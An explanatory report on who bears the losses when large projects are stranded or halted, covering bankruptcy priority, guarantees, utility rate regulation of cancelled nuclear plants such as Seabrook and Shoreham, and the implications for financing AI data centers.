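# Who Pays When Large Projects Are Halted: Stranded-Asset Precedents and AI Infrastructure

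## What is a stranded asset, and who loses first?

A stranded asset loses most of its value before its expected life ends, so its owners cannot recover its cost as planned. Examples include a power station that closes after ten years instead of forty and an office tower that never finds tenants. Someone has to bear the loss, though not necessarily the people who chose to build. Bankruptcy law, contracts, price regulation and politics all affect who bears it, often through arrangements made years before anything went wrong.

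People now ask who would pay for stranded data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), because utilities and lenders are making long-term financial commitments based on uncertain forecasts. Woods (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Who Gets the Bill?*, points out that someone must still finance the new transmission lines if AI growth disappoints. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data center's economic life may be shorter than the period over which it is financed. A deliberate pause on construction would also raise the question of who pays.

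### The basic terms

Different professions define "stranded" differently, and Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue* collects several of their definitions. The International Energy Agency calls an investment stranded if it stops earning an economic return before the end of the life its backers assumed when they invested. Accountants write down an asset and record a loss when its book value exceeds what the company could recover from it. Regulators speak of "stranded costs", a major topic in the 1990s, when the United States and Britain liberalized their power markets. Caldecott's preferred definition covers all of these and also includes assets that become liabilities, such as a reactor that would cost more to dismantle than its parts would sell for.

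The same plant can be stranded under one of these definitions but not another. For example, a power station may earn enough to cover its fuel and wages but never enough to recover what it cost to build. An economist would call it stranded, even though closing it would increase the loss.

A sunk cost is money already spent that no later decision can bring back. Salvage value is what an asset can be sold for, or is worth in another use, once its original purpose is gone. If a company has spent $1 billion on a half-built plant and could sell the site and the turbines for $400 million, the salvage value is $400 million and the sunk cost is the remaining $600 million. The recovery rate is the share of the amount owed that lenders get back after a borrower defaults, or fails to pay.

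### Why assets strand

Sometimes the owner abandons a project because costs rise or financing runs out, and finishing it is no longer worth the money. Nobody has banned the project, and a rival may still want the equipment, so its salvage value can hold up fairly well.

In other cases a government bans the project or stops paying for it. What the owner can salvage after a ban depends on how far the ban reaches, because the owner can move machines to another country but not a concrete dome. Withdrawing support can also do damage. Spain and Italy cut solar subsidies in 2014, and defaults on renewable energy projects peaked that year, according to Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026 Project Finance* (2026), which pools the loss records of 32 banks. Even so, lenders recovered an average of 98% on the 48 defaulted solar loans in its worldwide records. Global Credit Data suggests that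 standardized technology may explain such figures. Presumably it also helps that a solar farm can still sell electricity after losing its subsidy, while a banned plant cannot.

Demand may also fail to appear. In an article adapted from a 2002 talk to US telecommunications regulators, the economist Lawrence White recalls the American railroads of the 1880s and 1890s, which built more track than freight and passengers could support, and the empty "see-through" office buildings of the 1980s Sunbelt, whose backers had counted on expensive oil and a favorable tax law. A glut lowers salvage value because many owners are trying to sell the same thing at once.

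Finally, a new technology can displace an old one that still works. Caldecott cites canals displaced by railways and sailing ships displaced by steam, and treats such losses as an ordinary part of economic growth. (The environmental use of the term, for fossil fuels that climate policy may leave unburnable, became common only in the 2010s.) These causes can also combine. White observes that in the telecommunications glut, demand fell short of forecasts just as technical progress was multiplying the capacity of cable already in the ground.

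### The order of loss

Companies fund large projects with equity, which is shareholders' money, and debt, which is borrowed. Lenders are owed a fixed amount, and shareholders are entitled to whatever remains after the company has paid everyone it owes. Shareholders therefore lose first, and lenders lose only once the shareholders' money is gone.

US bankruptcy law builds on the same order. In *The Overstated Absolute Priority Rule*, Lubben (2016) describes a sequence in which secured creditors, who hold a claim on particular property such as the plant itself, are paid first, then unsecured creditors, then shareholders "if at all". *What a Corporate Bankruptcy Means for Shareholders*, a guide from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, adds that holders of subordinated, or junior, debt are paid after the other lenders, and that preferred stockholders come just ahead of common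 stockholders, who therefore bear losses first.

A company can survive bankruptcy, but its old shareholders seldom share in the recovery. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Investor Bulletin* explains that a reorganization plan usually cancels the old shares and that the new ones usually go to creditors. The lenders to a failed project may therefore end up owning it, at a price based on its current value rather than its original cost.

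The order is somewhat more flexible than the ladder implies, and Lubben calls the rule overstated in his title. In 2017, however, the Supreme Court held that a court dismissing a bankruptcy case cannot distribute the assets in a way that departs from the basic priorities unless the affected creditors consent, according to Willamette Law Online's summary, *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding Corp* (2017). Creditors can therefore bargain over the order, and FINRA notes that some reorganization plans leave shareholders something.

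Suppose a project costs $1 billion, of which shareholders put in $300 million and lenders $700 million. The project halts after all the money is spent, and the site and equipment sell for $400 million, leaving a total loss of $600 million. The lenders are repaid first, so they take the whole $400 million. They recover 57 percent of what they lent and lose $300 million. The shareholders lose their entire $300 million.

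If the salvage value is V and the debt is D, lenders receive the smaller of the two, and shareholders receive anything left over. Here D is $700 million, so lenders lose money only if V falls below that. If V were $400 million, lenders as a group would recover 57 percent of what they were owed. If $400 million of the debt were secured and $300 million junior, the secured lenders would recover everything and the junior lenders nothing.

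A 57 percent recovery is on the low side for project finance, meaning loans that depend on the revenue of a single project. Across 1,134 defaulted loans of this kind, Global Credit Data found an average recovery of 80 percent. But that average probably overstates recovery on projects that stop altogether, because a project can default and keep operating. A toll road with too little traffic, for example, may miss its loan payments and still collect tolls for decades. The 57 percent figure also ignores delay. Recovery took 1.6 years on average, and at an interest rate of 8 percent a year, 57 cents received that late is worth about 50 cents on the day of default.

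Some recoveries on ordinary corporate loans have been as low as in the example. Bloomberg Law's *Private Equity Leans on Weaker Credit Safeguards, Moody’s Says* (2025) reports that between 2023 and mid-2025 lenders with a first claim on collateral recovered an average of 57% on loans without regular financial tests and 66% on loans with them. Average recoveries vary less by rank than one might expect. Global Credit Data's *Recovery Rate Report 2026 Corporates* (2026), which covers almost 188,000 defaulted loans, reports that secured lenders recovered 76%, unsecured lenders 73% and subordinated lenders 61%. One likely reason is that banks require collateral from the borrowers they trust least.

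### How the loss moves to customers and taxpayers

A guarantee is a third party's promise to pay if the borrower does not. Suppose the same project's future customers have guaranteed its debt. When the project is halted, the salvage brings in $400 million and the customers pay the remaining $300 million, so the lenders lose nothing.

| | Money put in | Loss without a guarantee | Loss if customers guarantee the debt |
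|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| Lenders | $700 million | $300 million | $0 |
| Customers | $0 | $0 | $300 million |
| Total | $1 billion | $600 million | $600 million |

The guarantee makes the debt cheaper and easier to raise, because the lenders now depend on the customers' ability to pay and have less reason to worry about whether the project is a good idea. It doesn't reduce the total or help the shareholders.

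A take-or-pay contract has a similar effect because it obliges the buyer to pay whether or not anything is delivered or used. Hoffman (2012), in *Project Finance Off-Take Sales Contracts*, distinguishes it from a take-and-pay contract, under which the buyer owes money only if the seller produces something. *Single offtakers*, a guide by the project-finance consultancy Verdigris, says that the parties usually set the minimum payment high enough to repay the project's capital cost, and that the buyer or its parent company may guarantee it. If demand disappears, the seller's lenders still get their money and the buyer pays for output it doesn't need. Ghana, which signed at least 46 power purchase agreements between 2011 and 2016, is in that position. CONNEX's *Take or Pay Clauses in Renewable Energy* (2024) puts the cost of its unneeded power and gas at an estimated $450 million a year.

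Even an unconditional promise to pay can go partly unpaid when the sums are large enough. Between 1977 and 1982 many American pipeline companies signed take-or-pay contracts with natural gas producers at high prices. The pipelines passed much of the risk on to local gas distributors through "minimum bills", which made distributors pay part of a pipeline's costs even if they bought nothing. Then demand fell, and the federal regulator abolished the minimum bills as anticompetitive. The pipelines still owed the producers, but their customers were now free to leave. The US Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court, *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989), records how the parties settled. By the end of 1989 the producers, who on paper had carried no risk, had received about $8.6 billion, or 18.6 cents for each dollar of liability.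 The pipelines absorbed 39.3% of that payment and charged the rest to customers.

The same issue arises in public contracts. According to the World Bank, when a government hires a private company to build and run infrastructure, the payment model determines which of them bears the risk of weak demand. A company paid through user fees loses money when too few people use the infrastructure. If the government has promised fixed payments instead, taxpayers cover the shortfall.

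Regulated prices can pass a loss to customers who never agreed to bear it. An electric utility with a local monopoly charges prices that a regulator sets to cover its approved costs, and a substation or transmission line costs the same however little power flows through it. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that if a large new customer uses less power than the utility planned for, the utility can shift the unrecovered cost to its existing customers when the regulator next resets prices. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes the same outcome when a developer cancels a data center after the utility has built infrastructure for it. Households may never notice, because the cost reaches them as part of a general price increase. Neuman's *AI data centers* (2026) reports that it is difficult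 to determine how much residential customers pay for such infrastructure.

The last route is public rescue, in which a government steps in after the fact and can choose which claimants to protect. White objects to propping up losing investors, which he describes as "privatizing gains and socializing losses", but not to every use of public money. He argues that after the crash of the early 1990s, Japan's government should have protected bank depositors, let the banks' owners lose their stake and brought in new owners.

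### Sunk costs and the fight over a halt

In 1981, when the US Congress was reviewing funding for the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal project, its defenders argued that stopping so late would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". Pannell (2005), in *Thinking like an economist 14*, calls the remark a classic expression of the sunk-cost fallacy. The money is gone whether or not work continues, so it cannot count in favor of either choice. Finishing is worthwhile only if the value of the completed project, minus the remaining cost, exceeds its salvage value today.

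Suppose the $1 billion project, with its salvage value of $400 million, needs another $200 million to complete. If the finished plant would be worth $550 million, continuing yields a net $350 million, which is less than the salvage value, so the owners should stop. If it would be worth $700 million, continuing yields $500 million and they should finish, even though they will have spent $1.2 billion on a $700 million plant. The $1 billion already spent affects neither decision, so a project that nobody should have started can still be worth completing.

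Managers often ignore this advice. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reports on a paper by Guenzel, which notes that people are more likely to stay committed to ventures in which they have already invested heavily. Past spending also gives shareholders and lenders claims on the project, and a halt affects the two groups very differently.

Suppose now that the project, if finished, has a one-in-four chance of being worth $900 million and a three-in-four chance of being worth $100 million, after repaying the money needed to complete it. The average is $300 million, less than the $400 million available from stopping. But shareholders get nothing from a halt and have a one-in-four chance of $200 million if work continues, so they will push to continue. The lenders can have $400 million now or an average of $250 million later, so they will want to stop. If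 customers have guaranteed the debt, the lenders no longer care, and it is the customers who should ask for a halt, because stopping costs them $300 million and continuing costs them an average of $450 million. White saw the same temptation in the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators' delay left the owners of insolvent lenders free to take risky bets in the hope of recovering.

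Sunk costs may also make the losing side more effective in politics. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, model why governments give so much support to ailing industries. In a growing industry, any favor that companies win from government attracts new competitors, who erode the benefit. In a declining industry, newcomers could not earn back the cost of new plant, so they stay out and the existing companies keep what they win. The losers therefore have more reason to lobby. The model concerns subsidies and similar help, but an owner facing a halt has much the same incentive to lobby, either to keep building or to have somebody else pay for stopping.

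## How do regulators divide the cost of an abandoned power plant?

Under existing law, an American electric utility that abandons a half-built power plant can ask the state commission that sets its prices to let it charge customers for the plant. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, utilities made that request for dozens of cancelled nuclear reactors, and the commissions gave very different answers.

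### How a commission sets prices

Along with its local monopoly, a private electric utility has a legal duty to serve everyone in its territory. The commission tries to let it collect its costs plus a fair profit. Olson, in *Statutes Prohibiting Cost Recovery for Cancelled Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out the calculation, which comes down to one equation:

Revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

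The commission starts with twelve months of actual or projected figures, called a test year, which show the utility's taxes and its operating costs, such as fuel and wages. Depreciation repays the cost of each plant over its life. The rate base is the investment on which the utility may earn a return, and most states value it at original cost minus depreciation, plus some working capital. The allowed return is the average rate the utility must pay its lenders and shareholders, weighted by how much each provides. If it raises 60 percent of its money from lenders at 8 percent and 40 percent from shareholders at 10 percent, the allowed return is 8.8 percent.

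Suppose this utility has a rate base of $2 billion, operating costs of $400 million, depreciation of $70 million and taxes of $54 million. The commission sets prices to raise $700 million, which covers those three costs and a $176 million return on the rate base. A new $1 billion plant with a forty-year life would add $88 million of return and $25 million of depreciation in its first full year.

Traditionally, a plant enters the rate base only when it starts running, and until then the utility adds its financing costs to the plant's recorded cost. Some states, however, let utilities charge customers during construction. If a utility cancels the plant, the commission has to decide whether the utility can collect any of the cost from customers.

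### Two rules that disagree

A prudence review is a regulator's inquiry into whether spending was reasonable given what managers knew at the time. *Prudent Investment Test* (Burns, 1985) traces the idea to the Massachusetts commission in 1914 and credits a 1923 opinion by Justice Louis Brandeis with making it widely known. For a cancelled plant, commissions ask whether the utility was right to begin, spent money sensibly, was right to cancel, and cancelled as soon as the evidence justified it. The last question tends to cause the most argument. In *Violet v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, a federal appeals court said in 1986 that an investment is not imprudent merely because the plant never operated.

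Under the used-and-useful rule, customers pay only for plants that serve them. According to a summary quoted by Olson, commissions traditionally used the rule to exclude plants that were not yet operable, plants that benefited only outsiders, and plants that had stopped running because of obsolescence, repeated breakdowns or a government order. A utility can therefore lose its return on a plant because the government ordered it to stop running the plant.

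The two rules conflict when managers had good reasons both to start a plant and to cancel it. Customers repay the whole cost with a return under a pure prudence rule, but pay nothing under a strict used-and-useful rule. New York's commission consistently chose full repayment. Wyoming's commission allowed no repayment, and Oregon's did the same after voters passed a ballot measure against charging for property that was not providing service. Ohio's commission allowed partial repayment, but the state's supreme court overruled it.

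### The ten-year compromise

Most commissions split the cost between customers and shareholders. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a study by the US Energy Information Administration, examined commission rulings on 21 large cancellations. In 16 of them, at least one commission allowed partial recovery. Typically the utility could collect everything it had prudently spent, including financing costs up to the cancellation, but only in installments, most often over ten years, and with no return on the unpaid balance.

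Delay is what makes this a compromise. If the cost is C, the repayment period is n years and investors could earn r a year elsewhere at similar risk, the payments are worth

(C / n) × [1 − (1 + r)^−n] / r

on the day of cancellation. For a $1 billion plant, ten years and 10 percent, customers pay $100 million a year, and those payments are worth about $614 million. Investors bear the other $386 million, or 39 percent, even though they eventually receive every dollar they spent. If the commission also allowed a 10 percent return on the unpaid balance, customers would pay $200 million in the first year and $110 million in the last, and investors would lose nothing.

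A commission can adjust the split by changing the number of years over which customers repay the cost. Investors bear 24 percent of the loss if repayment takes five years and 57 percent if it takes twenty. Regulators can also refuse to let the utility charge customers for financing costs, as California's did for most of the cancelled Sundesert project. More recently, some states have refinanced the unpaid balance of closed plants with low-interest bonds.

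### The taxpayers' share

A company that cancels a plant can deduct the loss from its taxable income that year. If the tax rate is 50 percent and the company has enough income to deduct the full loss, writing off a $1 billion plant reduces its taxes by $500 million. If customers pay nothing, investors and taxpayers each bear half the loss.

Under the ten-year compromise, the government gets this money back over ten years. The company owes $50 million of tax on each $100 million that customers pay. Ten such tax payments total $500 million but are worth $307 million on the day of cancellation, so the delay costs taxpayers $193 million. Investors gain that amount, which cuts their share of the loss from 39 percent to 19 percent. Customers still bear 61 percent.

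The Energy Information Administration made a fuller calculation for a hypothetical reactor cancelled in 1983. It included the tax deductions for interest during construction, which had already lowered customers' bills before the cancellation. Its middle estimates were as follows, with rounding:

| Years over which customers repay | Investors | Ratepayers | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
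| 5 | 19% | 49% | 32% |
| 10 | 28% | 30% | 43% |
| 20 | 38% | 6% | 56% |
| 30 | 43% | −6% | 63% |

Ratepayers, the utility's customers, come out slightly ahead over thirty years because their early savings are worth more than their later payments. These are model estimates, and the ratepayers' share in the ten-year case ranges from 23 to 39 percent depending on the discount rate used for their future payments. But investors bear less than half the loss in every case. The deduction also gives utilities a reason to cancel plants that are further along in construction than those they would otherwise cancel.

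By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors after spending about $10 billion on them. These reactors made up 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity utilities had ordered. Six of them belonged to publicly owned utilities and accounted for $4.2 billion of the spending. Such utilities have no shareholders, so their customers have to pay unless the utility defaults on its bonds.

A commission's formal ruling can also be misleading about who pays. Oregon's commissioner made two utilities write off their cancelled plants against shareholders' equity, but let them keep the profit from buying back their own low-interest bonds at a discount. Utilities normally pass such gains on to customers, who would now also have to pay for more expensive future borrowing. After Ohio's supreme court barred utilities from charging customers for cancelled plants, the state's commission acknowledged that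 it could help utilities by raising their allowed return, according to *Nuclear Transition* (Tomain and Burton, 1987).

Occasionally an abandoned plant left no loss to divide. Potomac Electric Power sold the uranium it had bought for its cancelled Douglas Point plant at a profit larger than the cost of abandoning the project, and the District of Columbia's commission passed the net gain on to customers.

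### Judging an investment in hindsight

The law professor Richard Pierce (1984), in *Regulatory Treatment of Mistakes In Retrospect*, called these plants "mistakes in retrospect", meaning projects that their sponsors would not have started ten years earlier if they had known what they know today. A well-managed utility can make such a mistake. When utilities ordered most of the reactors they later cancelled, nuclear power looked like the cheapest source of steady electricity. A commission that penalizes utilities for those orders is relying on information that nobody had at the time.

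Judging spending in hindsight is especially harmful to investors whose profits are capped. Suppose a $1 billion plant has an even chance of being worth $2 billion or nothing. An unregulated owner gets $1 billion on average. A regulated owner who recovers all prudent spending gets $1 billion either way. But if the commission lets the owner recover the $1 billion only if the plant succeeds, the owner gets $500 million on average, and nobody would willingly build the plant.

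Investors can ask for a higher return to make up for this risk, and the regulatory economists Kolbe and Tye argued that allowed returns would have to rise. For example, an investor who wants to earn 10 percent a year on average but has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything needs about 12.2 percent in years without a loss. Customers would pay this premium on every plant, including the ones that work. Utilities also cannot simply decline to plan for growth. *From Streetcars to Solar Panels* says shareholders assume that customers' obligation to pay will match the company's obligation to invest.

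Consumer advocates replied that shareholders choose the managers, while customers often have no say in what a utility builds. Tomain and Burton quote Montana's commission, which called it "patently unfair" to charge ratepayers for failed projects they had no part in conceiving. The advocates also argued that protecting investors encourages waste. Wyoming's supreme court warned in 1984 that a utility with no risk of loss would take on ventures with very little chance of success. Prudence reviews offer limited protection against this because it is hard to reconstruct what managers knew years earlier. Tomain and Burton report that commissions seldom relied on imprudence, although New York's did in 1985 when it disallowed about $1.4 billion of overruns at the Shoreham plant.

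The worry about waste had some basis in the pricing formula, because a utility earns its return on what it invests. But the National Regulatory Research Institute's *Construction Cost Overruns in Electric Utilities* (1980) describes the incentive to overbuild as much weaker than it might once have been. Utilities' returns had stayed almost flat through the 1970s while inflation and interest costs accelerated.

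The consumer argument seems more persuasive about the decision to keep building than about the decision to start, because managers learn more each year and can act on it. A Texas ruling made roughly this distinction. The state's commission found that Houston Lighting & Power should have cancelled its Allens Creek reactor at least two and a half years earlier. It disallowed $166 million of the $362 million that the company wanted to recover, which meant the company could not charge that amount to customers. The commission also gave customers the related tax savings, so the penalty equaled a pre-tax loss of $277 million.

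A strict used-and-useful rule perversely rewards a utility for getting anything running. The owners of Ohio's Zimmer reactor cancelled it when it was 97 percent complete. They had spent $1.7 billion and needed another $1.8 billion to finish. Ohio law barred them from charging customers for a cancelled plant, but they could convert it to burn coal for a further $1.7 billion. Tomain and Burton say the threat of conversion pressured consumers into a settlement that left them paying some of the cost. Tomain and Burton favor making the industry bear its losses, and they regard the usual division between customers and shareholders as a political compromise that no economic theory can justify.

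### What the Constitution guarantees

Utilities also argued in court that refusing to pay for prudent spending took their property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. The main precedent was *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), in which the Supreme Court told judges to evaluate prices by their total effect, not by the method used to set them. Prices are valid if they allow the company to operate successfully, stay financially sound, attract capital and compensate investors for their risk, even if a particular plant earns no return.

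The U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to cancelled reactors in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989). In 1967 Duquesne Light, a Pennsylvania utility, joined four others in a plan to build seven reactors. The group cancelled four of them in 1980, after Duquesne had spent about $35 million on those four. An administrative law judge found that the group's decisions had been reasonable at every stage, and in January 1983 the state commission allowed Duquesne to recover the money over ten years. Weeks earlier, the legislature had barred utilities from charging for a plant until it was "used and useful in service to the public". Pennsylvania's supreme court held that the new law prohibited Duquesne from recovering the money.

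The US Supreme Court upheld that result. The $35 million was only 1.9 percent of Duquesne's rate base, and losing the repayments would reduce its annual revenue allowance by 0.4 percent. The company could still earn 16.14 percent on its shareholders' money. The Court declined to make either prudence or usefulness a constitutional requirement and left the choice to the states.

Because the loss was so small, the decision leaves open how large a loss a state could impose on a utility with much of its capital in a cancelled plant. The Court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods in a way that made investors bear the losses on bad investments but denied them the gains from good ones. Three justices added that judges may have to count all prudent spending when they decide whether a company's overall return is fair. Pennsylvania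 had already changed course in 1985, when it again allowed its commission to grant repayment for cancelled plants.

### When regulation failed to protect investors

Public Service Company of New Hampshire had much more at stake than Duquesne. It owned 36 percent of Seabrook, an idle nuclear plant that had cost $5.7 billion. Its share came to about $2.1 billion, or $5,700 for each of its 360,000 customers. New Hampshire law prevented the company from charging customers for a plant before completion, so it was financing Seabrook without any revenue from it. The state's supreme court had interpreted the same law as barring the company from recovering later spending if it cancelled the plant.

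In late 1987 the utility proposed that holders of some of its debt exchange their claims for new bonds and warrants (rights to buy its shares). The Christian Science Monitor's *Seabrook's chief owner fights bankruptcy on many fronts* reports that a group of bondholders called this a stopgap bailout and proposed instead to split the company in two, leaving the existing shareholders and unsecured creditors with a business called Seabrook Inc. *Seabrook plant files for bankruptcy* reports that by January 1988 the utility had defaulted on more than $700 million of unsecured bonds. It sought protection from its creditors, the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reorganization Plan Due for N.H. Utility*.

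Customers still faced the cost after the company's bankruptcy. In 1990 the state commission and the bankruptcy court approved a plan for the company's future prices. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *New Hampshire Issues Final Plan for Electric Restructuring* describes that agreement as the foundation for the company's sale to Northeast Utilities, a larger regional group. Seabrook eventually produced electricity, but it was expensive. Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that the reorganized company still had $800 million of stranded costs when New Hampshire later prepared to open its power market to competition, and that Northeast's finance chief warned the state's plan for competition could bankrupt the company again.

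Some of Seabrook's smaller owners were customer-owned cooperatives, which have no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. The New Hampshire Electric Cooperative defaulted on nearly $200 million of federal loans in 1988, according to *A Nightmare Named Seabrook*, an account from the cooperatives' national association, NRECA. The federal lender then tried to have the cooperative's local network sold to a neighboring utility to clear the debt, but the cooperative fought off the sale.

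## Who paid for Shoreham, a finished nuclear plant that never opened?

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), a private utility east of New York City, finished its Shoreham nuclear plant in the mid-1980s but never sold any electricity from it. LILCO gave up the plant under a deal with New York State that left customers with most of the cost. The company stayed solvent, whereas Seabrook's main owner went bankrupt even though that plant eventually ran.

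### From $75 million to $5.6 billion

LILCO proposed in April 1965 to spend $65–75 million on a nuclear plant, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Staff Study* (1996). In 1967 it chose a 540-megawatt reactor and estimated the cost at $124 million. Two years later it enlarged the design to 820 megawatts and raised the estimate to $217 million. When construction began in 1973, the estimate was $560 million, and the final cost was $5.6 billion. The bigger reactor explains little of the increase, because the cost per kilowatt rose from about $230 in the 1967 estimate to about $6,800.

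Financing accounted for $2 billion of the total. LILCO kept borrowing to complete the plant, and interest accumulated during each delay. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a one-year delay would have added $360 million in interest on the other $3.6 billion.

LILCO blamed most of the overrun on changing federal safety requirements, but the state's Public Service Commission, which set LILCO's prices, blamed the company's managers for much of it. The commission's prudence review took more than six years and found that LILCO had "lost effective control" of costs and schedules from the outset, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*. That finding led to the $1.4 billion disallowance of December 1985.

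### The evacuation dispute

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license a reactor without an evacuation plan, and it expected state and local governments to help write one. Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, withdrew from the planning in 1983. Opponents argued that Long Island had too few ways out. "You can't evacuate Long Island on a Sunday afternoon," one environmentalist told the Long Island Press (2011). Governor Mario Cuomo eventually decided that no plan would work. In May 1985 the county's chief executive changed his mind and ordered the county to take part, but a state judge ruled that he lacked the authority.

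Meanwhile the federal regulator allowed LILCO to test the plant at up to 5 percent of its capacity. LILCO ran the test in August 1985 because its managers expected a full license and thought waiting would add to the cost. But even a low-power test makes the fuel and parts of the plant radioactive. Decommissioning, which means removing the radioactive material so that the site is safe for other uses, later cost $181.5 million, and disposing of the fuel cost another $115 million. Together this was about 5 percent of what LILCO had spent on the plant. If LILCO had skipped the test, it might even have sold the fuel, as Potomac Electric sold the uranium for its cancelled plant.

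The county's refusal delayed Shoreham's license but did not prevent it. The federal regulator dropped the requirement for state and local participation in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. In April 1989, it licensed the plant to run at full power. To keep Shoreham closed, the state therefore needed either LILCO's consent or control of the company.

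In 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl accident, New York's legislature created the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), a public body with the power to decommission Shoreham. LIPA could also take over LILCO, by compulsory purchase if necessary, provided that doing so would not raise customers' rates. In the spring of 1988, LIPA bid $8.75, $10 and then $12 a share, and LILCO's board rejected all three offers. Time reported that the state had a $7.8 billion bid for the whole company ready when LILCO agreed in May to give up the plant.

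### The terms of the 1989 settlement

The two sides signed a final agreement in February 1989. LILCO promised never to run Shoreham as a nuclear plant and transferred it to LIPA for $1. The price was low because LILCO kept the right to charge customers for most of what it had spent. This right appeared in its accounts as a $4.2 billion "regulatory asset", an entry for costs that a regulator lets a utility collect from customers later. LILCO could collect the money over forty years, with a return on the unpaid balance.

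The settlement also provided for higher rates. The Public Service Commission approved increases of 5.4 percent in February 1989 and 5 percent in both December 1989 and December 1990. Three more increases of about 4 percent each came by the end of 1993. Compounded, the six increases come to 31 percent.

These increases were meant to return LILCO to "investment grade", the rating for bonds that are unlikely to default. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *LILCO* (1996) reports that at the end of 1988 the company needed $575 million to repay maturing debt and fund the next year's capital spending, but its operations were generating only $235 million. The commission's staff also argued that a financially stronger LILCO would probably lower bills eventually, because customers pay a utility's borrowing costs.

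LILCO agreed to reimburse LIPA for dismantling and maintaining the plant, and it passed those costs on to customers too. The state agreed to arrange for certain lawsuits against LILCO to be resolved.

One lawsuit was settled separately. Suffolk County had sued LILCO for lying to the commission to obtain rate increases, using the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed mainly at organized crime. In December 1988 a jury found that LILCO and one of its former presidents had lied three times about when Shoreham would be finished. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) put the damages at $22.8 million for the county and the possible liability to all customers at $1.8 billion.

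The trial judge threw out the county's own claims despite the verdict, but he approved a settlement for more than a million past and present customers. *County of Suffolk v. Long Island Lighting Co* (Weinstein, 1989) lists payments totaling $400 million, including up to $10 million for legal costs. LILCO could not raise rates to recover the money, so shareholders paid. Nearly half of the total was due in the last three years, 1997 to 1999, so at an interest rate of 10 percent, the payments were worth about $224 million in mid-1989.

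Weinstein accepted expert evidence that a larger sum would have a "boomerang effect" because investors would lose confidence in LILCO and demand higher interest, which the commission would then let LILCO charge to customers. Another expert testified that LILCO could afford to pay more, but Weinstein found him unconvincing.

### How the loss was divided

The State Comptroller's figures, together with the racketeering settlement, give the following division:

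| Cost | Amount | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction costs the commission disallowed | $1.4 billion | Shareholders |
| Remaining construction costs | $4.2 billion, plus a return | Customers, over 40 years |
| Decommissioning, closure and property costs | $965 million | Customers |
| Racketeering settlement | $400 million | Shareholders, mostly as payments to customers |

Customers bore nearly three-quarters of the total, even after subtracting what they received from the racketeering settlement. In 1994 Shoreham added $424 to the average residential customer's annual bills and $3,735 to the average commercial customer's, and it made up 32 percent of the average bill. LILCO's customers were paying 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the highest rate in the country and almost twice the national average.

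LILCO said its shareholders had also gone without about $1 billion in dividends over five years. Adding that to the $1.4 billion would probably count some of the loss twice, since money a company doesn't pay out still belongs to its shareholders. Federal taxpayers bore part of the shareholders' loss, because LILCO could deduct more than $780 million of the disallowed costs from its taxable income.

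Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* (1995) gives a much larger figure for customers, saying LILCO would collect $14 billion over forty years to recover its $4 billion investment and earn a $10 billion return. If LILCO recovered the $4 billion in equal installments, that return would be about 12 percent a year on the unpaid balance. Discounted at the same rate, the $14 billion was worth $4 billion in 1989, so it is a poor measure of what Shoreham cost. It shows how well investors did on this part of their spending, on which the usual ten-year compromise would have given them no return.

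Most of the loss came from building the plant rather than closing it. The $1.4 billion disallowance was a penalty for mismanagement that LILCO would have paid even if Shoreham had opened, and customers would probably still have owed most of the $4.2 billion. The closure left them paying for a plant that generated nothing and added dismantling and other costs, although $418 million of the $965 million was property taxes and similar payments, many of which would also have been due on an operating plant. The lost electricity is harder to value. Long Island had no immediate shortage, and the State Energy Office later agreed with LILCO that the island would not need more capacity until 2005, but a working reactor would still have saved fuel at other plants.

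Shoreham had almost no salvage value. LIPA had sold only about $873,000 of the plant's assets by April 1995. It considered converting the plant to natural gas, at an estimated cost of more than $215 million, and there was a proposal for a ferry terminal on the site, but neither went ahead.

### The public takeover and its debt

Long Island customers were still paying for Shoreham through their electricity rates in the mid-1990s, when state politicians returned to the idea of having LIPA buy LILCO. LIPA could sell tax-exempt bonds and would have no shareholders to pay. CNNMoney's *Lilco agreement reached* (1997) reported that customers could expect a rate cut of 15 to 20 percent.

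On May 28, 1998, LIPA acquired LILCO's electricity network and its 18 percent share of a working reactor upstate. The New York State Assembly's *Shedding Light On*, an analysis of the plan, gives this breakdown of the initial debt:

| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying LILCO's common stock | $2,498 million |
| Redeeming its preferred stock | $339 million |
| Refinancing LILCO's debt | $3,208 million |
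| LILCO debt taken over without refinancing | $476 million |
| Shoreham property tax settlement | $475 million |
| Issuance and related costs | $911 million |
| First-year construction, conservation and advocacy | $163 million |
| Total | $8,070 million |

Of this sum, only the $475 million for the tax settlement is entirely Shoreham's debt, though press accounts often attribute the whole sum to the plant. LILCO's stock and old debt had financed everything it owned, including the poles and wires. Shoreham's share can be estimated by adding the tax settlement to the $3.5 billion that LILCO still had to collect for the plant at the end of 1994. That gives about $4 billion, or half the total. The true share may be somewhat lower, because customers kept paying down the balance until 1998.

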